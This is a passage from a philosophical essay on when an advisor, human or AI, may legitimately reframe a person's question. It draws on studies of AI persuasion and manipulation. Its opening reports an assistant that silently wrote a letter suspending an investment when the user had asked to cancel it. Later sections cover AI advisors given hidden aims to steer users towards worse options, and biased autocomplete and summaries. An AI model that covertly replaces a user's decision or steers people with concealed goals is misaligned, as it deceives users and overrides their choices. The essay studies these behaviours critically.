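| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Asked whether the user wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

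Whenever the assistant questioned, resisted or asked first, the participant could get the letter immediately by repeating the instruction in one short reply, yet many people never sent the letter. Some may have had sensible second thoughts. People's intentions were also unsteady without interference, since 43 percent of those whose assistant simply complied said afterwards that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. We therefore can't treat every unsent letter as a decision the assistant blocked.

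The substituted letter is a much clearer failure. It appeared in full on the screen, but nothing marked the change. On average, participants rated this assistant no more likely to have questioned their decision than the one that complied. If they asked for a change of tone, the assistant returned a more polished letter that still suspended the investment. Of the 45 people who sent the wrong decision, 11 later said they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have agreed with it all along or come to accept what they had already done.

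The study shows that an assistant can change what someone does without giving them a chance to say no. It covers only one imaginary investment, though, and doesn't show how often assistants do this in ordinary use.

### Should a serious warning be easy to dismiss?

A patient with crushing chest pain might hear the pharmacist's warning and reply, "Just tell me which antacid." The four conditions seem to imply that the pharmacist should go back to comparing antacids, which would be terrible. Forethought's draft guidance has a similar difficulty. It makes the case for raising a concern depend on both the stakes and how receptive the user is likely to be, but the people least willing to hear a warning may need it most.

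A warning can be hard to miss and still be easy to decline. The patient's reply suggests they haven't understood the danger, so they haven't really declined the warning. The pharmacist should repeat it more bluntly: "This could be a heart attack, and an antacid won't treat it." Repeating a warning until someone understands it is different from repeating it until they obey. The pharmacist can also call an ambulance and refuse to sell the antacid. Those steps go beyond advice and need their own justification, which an immediate threat to life can provide.

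Making warnings harder to dismiss is a poor general solution, because the extra effort deters people whether or not the warning is good. In Yang's experiment, citing the user's own earlier reasons had no detectable advantage over merely reopening the decision. Even when the assistant only asked permission to give an opinion, the share of people who sent the letter was almost 28 percentage points lower. Yang concludes that assistants should save such pauses for decisions important enough to justify them.

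High stakes can also be a reason for the advisor to hold back. Saghai thinks an influence can be justified even if it is hard to resist, and he would allow fairly controlling measures for choices that do little to shape someone's life. But he thinks some choices, including certain ones about reproduction and the end of life, are so central that other people should control them as little as possible. An advisor who pushes harder as the stakes rise would push hardest on those choices. An advisor has better reason to persist when the principal may have missed an urgent fact than when the two disagree only about what matters.

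A principal can also ask an advisor in advance to be hard to refuse. One programmer in Yang's collection told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because they wanted to learn to design the program themselves. When they later asked for complete code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. A hospital manager could tell an advisor, "Don't let me sign anything until I've checked the patient numbers." The advisor would then have good reason to insist on the patient numbers, but not on energy.

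## Would the principal endorse the reframing on reflection?

An advisor passes the endorsement test if the principal, informed and reflecting, would approve of the advice. The test can excuse an advisor who fails other tests for a good reason, such as the pharmacist who never compares the antacids, because nearly anyone who survived a heart attack would be grateful. But suppose the hospital manager bought scanner B a year ago, after the advisor turned a question about cost into one about energy, and is happy with it. The manager's happiness seems to count in the advisor's favour, but it may be a result of the advice. If the advisor persuaded the manager to care about energy, the manager will now judge the advice partly by how much energy it saved.

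### What does it mean to endorse an influence?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt's concern is whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. He would ask whether the manager wants to let electricity use affect this purchase. The manager might say yes, or might realise that a slogan had swayed them and wish it hadn't.

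Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view, in which autonomy is the capacity to reflect on what one wants and either accept it or try to change it. He added that the reflection has to be the person's own. If the manager approves of their own concern for energy because someone hypnotised them, the approval doesn't count.

John Christman thinks that for an attitude to be someone's own, they must also not reject it after considering how they acquired it. The manager would have to learn why they started caring about energy. They might be content to learn that the advisor had reminded them of the board's promise, but not that the advisor says "the real question" to every client because it stops them arguing.

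Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, side with this historical approach. They point out that asking whether people act on their current values assumes they formed those values properly. Because there is little agreement on what makes a change of values authentic, they propose as a minimum condition that the person be able to become aware of the change. A manager who doesn't know their priorities have shifted can't ask whether the shift suits them.

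Peter Railton's 1986 account is a theory of what is good for a person, not of autonomy, but it offers another way to interpret "informed and reflecting". He asks what a fully informed version of someone, who made no errors of reasoning, would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make that worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids. In our case, we would imagine a version of the manager who knows how many patients will come, what electricity will cost, what the board promised and who pays the advisor, and ask what that version would want the real manager to consider.

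These accounts can give different verdicts on the same reply. Suppose the advisor raised energy to earn a commission, the manager is glad to care about it, and the hospital will benefit from using less. On Frankfurt's account, the manager endorses the reframing. On Railton's, the manager probably does too, because a fully informed manager would want energy considered, whoever brought it up. On Christman's, the manager may reject it after learning about the commission. Christman's account fits the endorsement test best because the test is about "having had the question reframed", which includes how the advisor did it.

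### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein used a similar standard, that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden has long argued that it is hard for planners to meet this standard without imposing values. People's actual judgements are often inconsistent, and those are the cases in which planners most want to nudge them. So planners look instead to what people would choose with full information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control.

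In a 2016 paper, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux objected that this assumes there is a rational agent inside each of us whose preferences would emerge if we removed the mistakes. Psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent. Someone who orders cake after saying they want to eat better may have weak self-control, or may want both things and have no settled view about how to trade them off. A planner who says the "real" person wants the salad is choosing between the two for them.

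The scanner advisor could do the same by saying, "You'd thank me if you thought about it." Perhaps the manager would, but the advisor has only imagined a more thoughtful manager who shares the advisor's view of energy.

Sunstein conceded part of this in 2018. He thought the standard works well when people already have a clear preference that a nudge helps them satisfy, as when a navigation app directs a driver to their chosen destination. He thought it also works when people agree that they lack self-control. But sometimes people would be content with the result of either of two nudges, or their later preferences depend on which one they got. The standard then doesn't give a single answer. This is often the case with advice to someone undecided.

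### How a reframing can produce its own approval

The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. The advisor's reply changes how much the manager cares about energy, or how much they think about it.
2. Later, someone asks the manager whether changing the question was a good idea.
3. The manager answers using their current priorities, which come partly from the reply.
4. Those priorities favour the new question, so the manager approves.
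5. If the advisor had pushed some other priority equally well, the manager would have approved of that instead.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the manager scores each scanner on cost and energy. The cost score is the number of scans per €1,000, which is 50 for A and 45 for B. The energy score is 40 for A and 50 for B. Before a vivid conversation about energy, cost counts for 90 percent of the total and energy for 10 percent, so A scores 49 and B scores 45.5. Afterward, each counts for half, so A scores 45 and B scores 47.5.

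The manager buys B. The conversation prevented a 2.5-point mistake by the new weights but caused a 3.5-point mistake by the old ones. If the advisor had instead frightened the manager about the budget until cost was all they cared about, the manager would have bought A and been just as grateful.

Many people hope to build AI that helps humans achieve their goals, but those goals are partly unsettled and open to manipulation. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about designing future AI, argues that it is very hard to find a principled difference between changing someone's goals well, which we call counsel, and changing them badly, which we call manipulation. We often choose between the two words according to whether we like the result. The person's later approval doesn't settle the question in the extreme case, because someone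 who has been successfully brainwashed is delighted that it happened.

We can't solve this by ignoring all approval that comes after a change of values. Someone who learns to love opera will judge the lessons by tastes they acquired from those lessons, yet nobody thinks the teacher manipulated them. We also can't simply hold people to their earlier values. The post discusses Max Harms's stopgap of penalising an AI for making a person's values differ from what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a harmless conversation about the history of philosophy.

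Another option is to call advice good if it moves the person towards what they would have concluded alone with unlimited time to think. This is close to Railton's informed self and has similar problems. According to the post, such reflection might not have a definite result, and a person might not stay sane through an infinite amount of it.

An experiment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, comes close to the fifth step in real life. Fifty experts in causal analysis worked with an AI agent to make four decisions about an analysis and then recommend whether to continue a policy. For each decision, the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The experts didn't know that the agent had been told which option to favour.

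On the four analytical decisions, the experts went with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were defensible, so these results don't show that the experts chose badly. But if the coin toss had gone the other way, many of them would presumably have defended the opposite choice as their own.

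### Honest predictions and changed preferences

We can narrow the problem by separating what a person expects to happen from what they want. Suppose an advisor honestly tells the manager that scanner B will use less electricity and that the hospital won't have enough patients to fill A. If the manager then changes their plan, they are still pursuing what they wanted before, so honesty is enough to make the influence acceptable. But if the advisor tries to make the manager care more about energy for its own sake, honesty doesn't seem enough, and the advisor should ask first.

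Much good reframing changes the principal's predictions without changing their values. Correcting the patient numbers does this, and so does mentioning the board's promise, if the manager already wants to keep the board's promises. In both cases the manager can judge the advice by the values they started with, so their approval doesn't depend on values the advisor introduced.

The line is less clear when an advisor directs a principal's attention. Ms Jackson's doctor gave her an accurate prediction, and Jill's layoffs were a real worry, but in both cases someone chose which truth to emphasize. An advisor can raise the weight a principal gives energy from 10 percent to 50 by spending half an hour reporting only accurate facts about it. Facts can also change what people want. Someone who learns how a farm treats its animals may stop wanting the meat, and it would be strange to say they should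 have consented before hearing about it.

The forum post seriously considers requiring that an advisor have no stake in what the principal ends up wanting, but rejects this for advisors who have to explain something new and difficult. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and keeps trying until they understand, so the explainer cares about the effect on the listener's mind, and what people believe affects what they want. This seems right, but it leaves room for a narrower rule. The advisor can care whether the manager understands B's electricity use without caring whether the manager buys B. An advisor who keeps explaining after the manager has understood is probably trying to make the sale.

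### Asking for approval beforehand

If the reframing biases the principal's later approval, one solution is to get approval first. The principal could say at the start, "If I've forgotten something the board has committed to, tell me, even if I only asked about cost." The advisor hasn't yet mentioned energy, so the approval can't result from the reframing. The forum post also suggests judging an influence in advance for this reason.

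The manager can only approve a kind of reframing, though, and may describe it too broadly or too narrowly. "Tell me what I'm missing" would let the advisor bring up any cause. "Tell me about the power bill if the price leaves it out" is safe but wouldn't have covered the patient numbers. Reframings are often most valuable when the principal couldn't have thought to ask for them.

The advisor may also have shaped the prior approval. If the manager has consulted the same advisor every week for two years, today's request to "always consider sustainability" may be the result of a hundred earlier conversations. Buijsman and colleagues worry about this kind of gradual change. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did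 the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 percent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 percent when it didn't. People who pick up a preference this way could sincerely approve, in advance, of more advice in the same direction.

The best prior approval is specific, recent, and given before the principal began to rely on the advisor, and ticking a box to accept a company's terms of service meets none of these conditions.

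### Showing both questions

The advisor can also put the two framings side by side and let the principal choose between them:

> "A gives you 5 more scans per €1,000, but B is better on energy. The cost comparison is enough if you only have to stay within budget, but energy matters too if the board will hold you to its energy promise."

The manager can now weigh the cost when deciding whether they approve of considering energy. A question such as "Are you glad I raised energy?" invites them to think about energy alone, which makes them more likely to favor it simply because nothing else was mentioned.

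This test works better if the principal commits to a view first. The trainee teachers in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* were less easily misled when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. According to the paper, early advice can affect how people understand the problem by drawing their attention to particular cues. A manager who writes down "cost 90, energy 10" before the conversation can see afterwards how far their view has moved and ask themselves why.

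Showing two framings side by side doesn't guarantee fairness when the same advisor writes both. The advisor could describe the cost comparison as flatly as the chatbots described the unsponsored books. The advisor also chose these two framings from many, and the manager won't see the one about shortening waiting lists.

We could check whether the order matters by showing some managers the cost comparison first and others the energy comparison first. If each group prefers whichever it saw first, their approval is weak evidence for either question. But Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that framing effects are less common than popular books suggest, and that many choices come out about the same under any equivalent wording. If managers prefer to include energy whichever comparison they see first, we have better reason to think that the preference is theirs.

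Side-by-side comparison may come too late for someone who has already absorbed a bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved towards the bias, even when they were warned beforehand or had the bias explained to them afterwards. Telling people that a suggestion was slanted is different from giving them the best case for the other side, so a later comparison might still help. But the results suggest that an advisor should present both framings together rather than offer the second as a correction.

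### Approving of the method as well as the result

The third repair is to ask separately whether the manager is glad to have bought B and whether they are happy with how the advisor led them to that choice. Ms Jackson might conclude, after a peaceful few months at home, that she was better off without the treatment. She could still be furious that her doctor chose the frightening number to save the treatment for somebody else.

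*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separated decisions from reasons by using each participant's own values to create three advisors. One matched both the decision those values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. An advisor that matched only the decision would do well on a test that measured only results. It would still be unreliable, because its advice would be unpredictable in later cases where the reasons and the decision diverge.

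Asking about the method also covers the commission. A manager may approve of B and of having heard about energy, but change their mind after learning that the advisor was paid to mention it. This repair applies Christman's condition directly.

This test depends on the principal knowing what the method was, and the experts who worked with the AI agent suggest that principals may not. Most of them recalled their decisions accurately but didn't mention the agent when explaining them. Someone would have to tell them that a coin toss had set the agent's leanings. If a human advisor has a hidden motive, or an AI system has a leaning nobody has measured, there may be no one who can tell the principal about it.

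An advisor can also shift the manager's opinions about method. After long enough with an energy enthusiast, the manager may come to believe that hospitals need a firm push and that a loaded phrase is an acceptable way to give it. They would then approve of both the result and the method. This should happen less often, because the advisor has to change more of the manager's mind, but the advisor's influence would still have produced the approval.

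### Why satisfaction is a poor stand-in

Companies ask whether a reply was helpful, but rarely whether the user would endorse a reframing on reflection. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what the question about helpfulness can detect in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. A revised version appeared in PNAS in September 2026.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that gave 233 people either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones, and people rated the options before and after talking with an AI advisor. One advisor tried to help. A second had a hidden aim of scoring points. It got 100 for moving the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either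 of the other bad ones, and none for the best. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

Nonalgorithmic reports that, in the PNAS version, the hidden aim multiplied the odds that someone would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. For someone who started with a 20 percent chance of preferring a worse option, multiplying the odds by five would raise that chance to about 56 percent. The tactics had no reliable effect beyond that of the hidden aim.

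The 2025 version gives people's opinions of the advisors. Nobody asked about hidden motives, so the last two columns count only people who mentioned them.

| Advisor | Helpful (financial) | Helpful (emotional) | Noticed a motive (financial) | Noticed a motive (emotional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to help | 97.5% | 87.1% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | 86.8% | 86.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

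The ratings gave some warning in the financial decisions, where they fell as the advisors got worse and more people became suspicious. But in the emotional decisions, people rated the advisor with a hidden aim almost exactly as helpful as the honest one, though they switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the hidden-aim advisor and 12.8 percent with the honest one. A company that looked only at these ratings would have seen no reason to worry. The decisions were hypothetical, so we don't know how many people would have acted on them, and some might have changed their ratings after living with the result.

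*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user hands over to the AI either moral judgements or decisions and actions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, the risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average.

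Some users who had sent personal messages written by the AI later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could only analyse single conversations, so they couldn't measure how many people who gave a thumbs-up came to regret it. They also accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer. And people feel regret only when something triggers it. A person whose message upset a friend finds out quickly. But Sharma and colleagues also found users who had taken up conspiracy theories with the AI's encouragement and acted on them, and those who still believe the theories have no reason to regret what they did.

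However, people don't always prefer an advisor who tells them what they want to hear. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants showed no preference for greater sycophancy. The AI tended to support people's initial leanings, but its advice on average moved them away from those leanings, apparently because it was also informative. People can therefore be satisfied with good advice, but they can be satisfied with bad advice nearly as well.

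### Does it help to wait for the outcome?

If people rate advice too early, we could ask them later. In *RLHS* (2025), Kaiqu Liang, Haimin Hu and colleagues tried this in the stage of training that relies on people's ratings. They argue that a person who rates a reply straight away is partly rating the outcome they expect, and the reply itself can raise that expectation. A shopping assistant might learn to say that a television has a feature it lacks, because the customer is still happy when they give the rating.

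In their method, the rater sees a simulated outcome before rating the advice. For example, the customer sees that the television doesn't have the feature, then judges the advice. In tests with AI advisors on shopping, restaurants and online courses, training on these later ratings produced advice that served users better than training on immediate ratings did.

Hindsight of this kind corrects false predictions. It would expose an advisor who said that scanner B gave more scans per euro, since the manager would see the scan count at the end of the year. It does much less to correct changed values. A manager who now cares deeply about energy will see the lower power bill and scan count and still feel well advised, much as most people who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after the debriefing.

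### What each kind of approval can show

A principal can give an advisor permission in advance to raise a certain kind of issue. If the principal did so before much contact with the advisor, that permission is the best evidence that the advisor isn't relying on values it planted in the principal. But the permission can't show that the advisor raised the issue at the right time or described it fairly.

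Approval is informed when the principal knows about the method and the advisor's interests and has seen the original question answered. Such approval shows that the reframing didn't depend on hiding those things. It is strong evidence against covert substitution when the worry is a commission or a concealed figure, but weaker evidence when the advisor has spent months changing what the principal cares about.

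People judging in hindsight know how things turned out, but luck can distort their judgment. The manager may blame the advisor because scanner B broke down, even though neither of them could have predicted it.

Disapproval is usually stronger evidence than approval. A manager who has come to care about energy but still objects to how the advisor raised it is objecting despite the advisor's influence. The users' regret in Sharma's study is good evidence for the same reason.

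Usually, though, an advisor has to decide whether to reframe before any of this evidence exists, and can only guess whether the principal will approve. "Would the user thank you?" is a reasonable question, as long as the advisor also asks which values the thanks would rest on. The pharmacist expects thanks from someone who already wanted to stay alive, while the energy enthusiast may be expecting thanks based on values that the manager doesn't yet hold and the enthusiast hopes to instill.

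## Can a reframing pass all four tests and still serve the advisor?

Each of the four tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy, since a legitimate reframing can fail it and an illegitimate one can pass it.

### Where each test goes wrong

When a couple ask a lawyer to tidy up a contract and she tells them they don't need one, she fails the explicitness test because she doesn't announce that she is changing the question. She has done nothing wrong, since the couple can't miss the change. Another advisor might pass the test by saying "I'm going to talk about energy, because B's manufacturer pays me," and then invent a figure for B's power bill. Full disclosure nearly rules out covert substitution, because the manager knows whose priorities are involved, but the advisor can still lie.

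A reframing can be legitimate without passing the answer test, as when the pharmacist calls an ambulance without comparing antacids. It can also pass the test and still serve the advisor, as when the advisor slips in that A gives "slightly more scans per euro, though not enough to matter."

A legitimate reframing can be hard to decline, as it was for the programmer who told an assistant not to write complete code and was glad when it later refused to write it. A reframing that is easy to decline can also be bad. Suppose the advisor wrongly believes that B will halve the power bill, and drops the subject as soon as the manager seems bored. The manager can easily say no, but a manager who is interested will base the decision on a false figure.

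A reframing can fail the endorsement test and still be legitimate when other people have something at stake. Suppose a manager asks how to install a scanner by Friday, and the advisor replies that the quick method would expose the technicians to radiation. Even on reflection, the manager might wish the advisor had kept quiet, because now the hospital has to pay for shielding. The advisor was still right to mention the risk. Passing the test doesn't prove that a reframing is legitimate either, because the advice itself may have led the person to approve of it.

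### Six replies

The table applies all four tests to six replies. The sixth comes from an advisor who gives the manager many pieces of advice over a year.

| Reply | Explicit? | Question answered? | Easy to decline? | Endorsed on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected premise: "A, if you run both at full capacity. With only 40,000 patients, it's B." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
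| Answer with a remark: "Scanner A. B uses less electricity, if that matters to you." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Replaced question: "The real question is which scanner is sustainable. Buy B." | No | No | Only if the manager has the figures | Depends on what the board promised |
| Disclosed sales pitch: "A is better on cost. B's maker pays me, and I'd like to show you why you might still want B." | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Depends on how fair the pitch is |
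| Urgent warning: "That could be a heart attack. I'm calling an ambulance, and we can talk about antacids later." | Yes | Not yet | No | Almost certainly |
| One-sided advisor: answers every question in full, then adds a true point, but only ever one that favours saving energy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, for each reply |

The number of tests passed would be a poor way to rank these. The urgent warning fails two tests but is the best thing the pharmacist could say. The sales pitch may pass all four, though I say "mostly" because people can find a recommendation harder to refuse once the advisor has admitted to gaining from it.

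The one-sided advisor gets the same results as the advisor who answered "Scanner A" and mentioned electricity. The two advisors may even have written the same reply. The manager could not tell from that reply whether the advisor mentions whatever seems useful or only ever mentions energy.

### What forty good replies can do

Accurate information can steer people simply because it is the information they get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of nutrition labels, which might lead shoppers to choose food for their health rather than for its taste. A label can list calories accurately but include nothing about how the food tastes.

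Suppose the hospital makes 40 purchases in a year, and in each one the cheaper machine narrowly beats a greener one on the manager's own criterion. Each time, the advisor could truthfully add that the greener machine uses less power, that it takes longer to repair, or both. The manager switches to the greener machine a quarter of the time if they hear only about power, but stays with the cheaper one if they hear both points or neither.

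The one-sided advisor always mentions power but never repairs, so the hospital buys ten greener machines that it otherwise wouldn't have. In all 40 cases, the manager had the cost comparison, heard nothing false and was free to say no.

We could fix the tests by applying them to the advisor's policy instead of to each reply. To be explicit, the advisor would then have to say, "I only bring up points that favour saving energy," and the manager would know to ask about repairs. The manager would also be much less likely to endorse that policy than any single remark about electricity.

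This helps, but someone has to notice the policy before they can test it. The manager has all 40 replies but may not know what the advisor left out. With an AI advisor, 40 managers at different hospitals might each get one reply, so none of them would see a pattern even if the AI had shifted ten of their purchases.

### Whose priorities explain the reframing?

The explicitness test requires the advisor to give a reason for changing the question, but the stated reason may not be the real one. We can check by asking whether the advisor would have changed the question in the same way if its own interest had been reversed and the principal's had stayed the same.

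An advisor who earns a commission on scanner B mentions its low electricity use. We can test what explains the remark by imagining that A's manufacturer pays the commission instead, while the hospital and its board's promise stay the same. If the advisor would still have mentioned electricity, the hospital's needs are enough to explain the remark. If the advisor would have praised A's repair service instead and not mentioned electricity, the commission explains it.

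An equally competent advisor who favored quick repairs would give the same 40 cost comparisons as the one-sided advisor but add different remarks. So the answers follow the manager's priorities, while the remarks come from the advisor's own. The pharmacist earns money from antacids and nothing from ambulances. The warning already went against the pharmacist's interest, so we have little need to imagine a pharmacist with different interests.

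This criterion resembles Klenk's criterion for manipulation, but his is whether the influencer would have dropped a method that revealed no reasons, not whether a different interest would have changed the advice. The two criteria can give different results. Klenk doesn't count a marketer as a manipulator for putting up a poster that lists a medicine's real benefits. But the marketer would presumably have listed a rival medicine's benefits if the rival had paid, so the poster fails the counterfactual criterion. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level for the customers' sake passes that criterion if she would do the same whatever the profit on salad. Klenk still counts this as manipulation, because the placement doesn't show anyone a reason to eat salad.

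The poster also shows that failing the criterion isn't always wrong, because people know who pays for posters and so this one isn't covert.

A reframing can pass all four tests even when the advisor has mixed motives. If the advisor would have mentioned electricity because of the board's promise alone, the commission made no difference, and the manager got the same advice an advisor without a commission would have given. The advice may still be bad, since an unbiased advisor can get the patient numbers wrong.

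The criterion is harder to apply to people who sincerely believe that their interests and the principal's are the same. Werner's Egon, who thinks other people are at their best when they serve him, is easy to catch because his advice would change whenever his needs did. An energy enthusiast might object that saving energy is in every hospital's interest, so we can't reverse the advisor's interest and keep the hospital's the same. The best reply is to keep what this hospital has said it wants and imagine an advisor who isn't enthusiastic about saving energy. If that advisor wouldn't have mentioned energy, the enthusiasm explains the remark, however sincere it is.

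### Priorities that nobody intended

In the cases so far, somebody wanted a particular outcome, but an AI advisor can also have a leaning that nobody chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever sells more. Such an algorithm could end up using tactics we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

Language models can slant a text even when their task is only to shorten it. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the models made the summaries more positive. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that models can also learn from human-written text to justify the status quo, which makes other ways of seeing a social issue less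 salient.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether such a leaning can change people's opinions when the text is accurate. In their preregistered experiment, published in PNAS Nexus, 1,912 participants in the United States each read summaries of two events. These were the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a 1968 campaign by students who wanted universities to teach the histories and cultures of students of colour.

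Some people read summaries from Wikipedia, and others read one of three versions written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. After each summary, people gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

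| Summaries read | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d compares the difference between two groups with how much people vary within them. If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means a randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. All three differences were statistically significant. The default summaries moved opinions about half as far as the summaries the researchers had deliberately made liberal.

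The result for the default summaries is fragile, though. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis moderately supported the absence of an effect. The deliberately liberal version moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives.

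Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline either, because its editors also choose what to emphasise. The experiment shows that the two accounts led to different opinions, but it doesn't show which account was slanted. There is some evidence that the model's was, since Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave a liberal framing to many similar events, even when it wasn't told to act as a historian. They tested only one model, and others may lean differently.

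In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell, the study's senior author, calls the effects modest but says they "could compound" for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible, and such compounding is how the one-sided advisor got ten machines bought. But each participant read only two summaries and gave their opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether small shifts add up or fade.

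The four tests are of little use for judging these summaries. Someone who asks what happened in Seattle in 1919 and gets an accurate account has an answer. The model hasn't changed the question, so it has no change to announce, and the reader sees nothing to decline. The counterfactual criterion does apply, as long as "interest" includes any priority that isn't the principal's. If a model with a different leaning would have stressed different facts, the leaning explains the emphasis, even if nobody gains from it.

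### Can anyone manipulate without meaning to?

People seem to manipulate each other without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she feels have neglected her. The gifts make them feel guilty, which looks like manipulation even though Joan never consciously meant it. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires no more intent than wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how you get them to do it. Anyone who thinks it requires a conscious aim can reply that Joan isn't manipulating her relatives.

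With software, there may be no one like Joan. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes a hypothetical designer who asks an automated process for a "good" website and gets one that exploits its visitors. Many people would call the result manipulative, even though the designer meant no harm and the process had no intentions.

Klenk handles such cases by replacing intention with function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping subscribers, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching. Neither performs its function by showing people reasons, so both are manipulative on his view. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* presents this approach's single account of individuals, groups and automated systems as an advantage.

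The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several alternatives. We could require intention and conclude that software never manipulates anyone, or say that manipulation requires no state of mind at all. The encyclopedia predicts that many readers will dislike both. Jessica Pepp and colleagues allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense of the word, while Sven Nyholm prefers to call their influence "manipulation-like". Another option is to blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses attributing to the AI an intention taken from its designer, its user or the product itself, or inferring one from foreseeable effects. Taking the intention from another source works well if a company has told its chatbot to sell scanner B, but less well if nobody chose the chatbot's leaning.

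Klenk's view may not cover the historical summaries. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), which applies the view to generative AI, excludes purely accidental influence. A summary's function is presumably to inform readers, or perhaps to please them, and making them more sympathetic to strikes looks like a side effect. If so, the summaries influence readers without manipulating them.

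The view may also cover too much. If a developer trained a model only to win users' approval, nothing it wrote would have the purpose of revealing reasons, so even "Scanner A gives more scans per euro" would count as manipulative. Klenk admits that avoiding such a broad verdict on generative AI is a challenge for his view. One possible reply is that a developer who trains a model to explain its answers gives those answers the function of revealing reasons. But then the same sentence could be manipulative when one model writes it and not when another does.

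Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, treats the lack of an identifiable human intention as a reason to ask how we should evaluate the influence, not as an excuse for it. That seems right, since a manager who buys the wrong scanner because of an advisor's accidental leaning still has the wrong scanner. Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame. An accidental leaning can also become intentional if the company learns of it and decides to leave it in place.

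### Does the motive matter if the principal is informed and free?

One could reasonably object to focusing on the advisor's motives. The manager wants a good scanner, and a good argument for buying one is no weaker when the advisor is greedy. If the figures are right, the reasons are good and saying no is easy, it is hard to see what the manager has lost because the advisor hoped for a commission.

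The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, so it takes away less autonomy than critics suppose. She thinks much of it is harmless or even valuable, and gives courtship as an example.

Knowing about an advisor's motive can even do harm. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, under instructions not to deceive them or make up evidence. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. If economists are right that these beliefs were misconceptions, distrust made people less likely to accept the truth.

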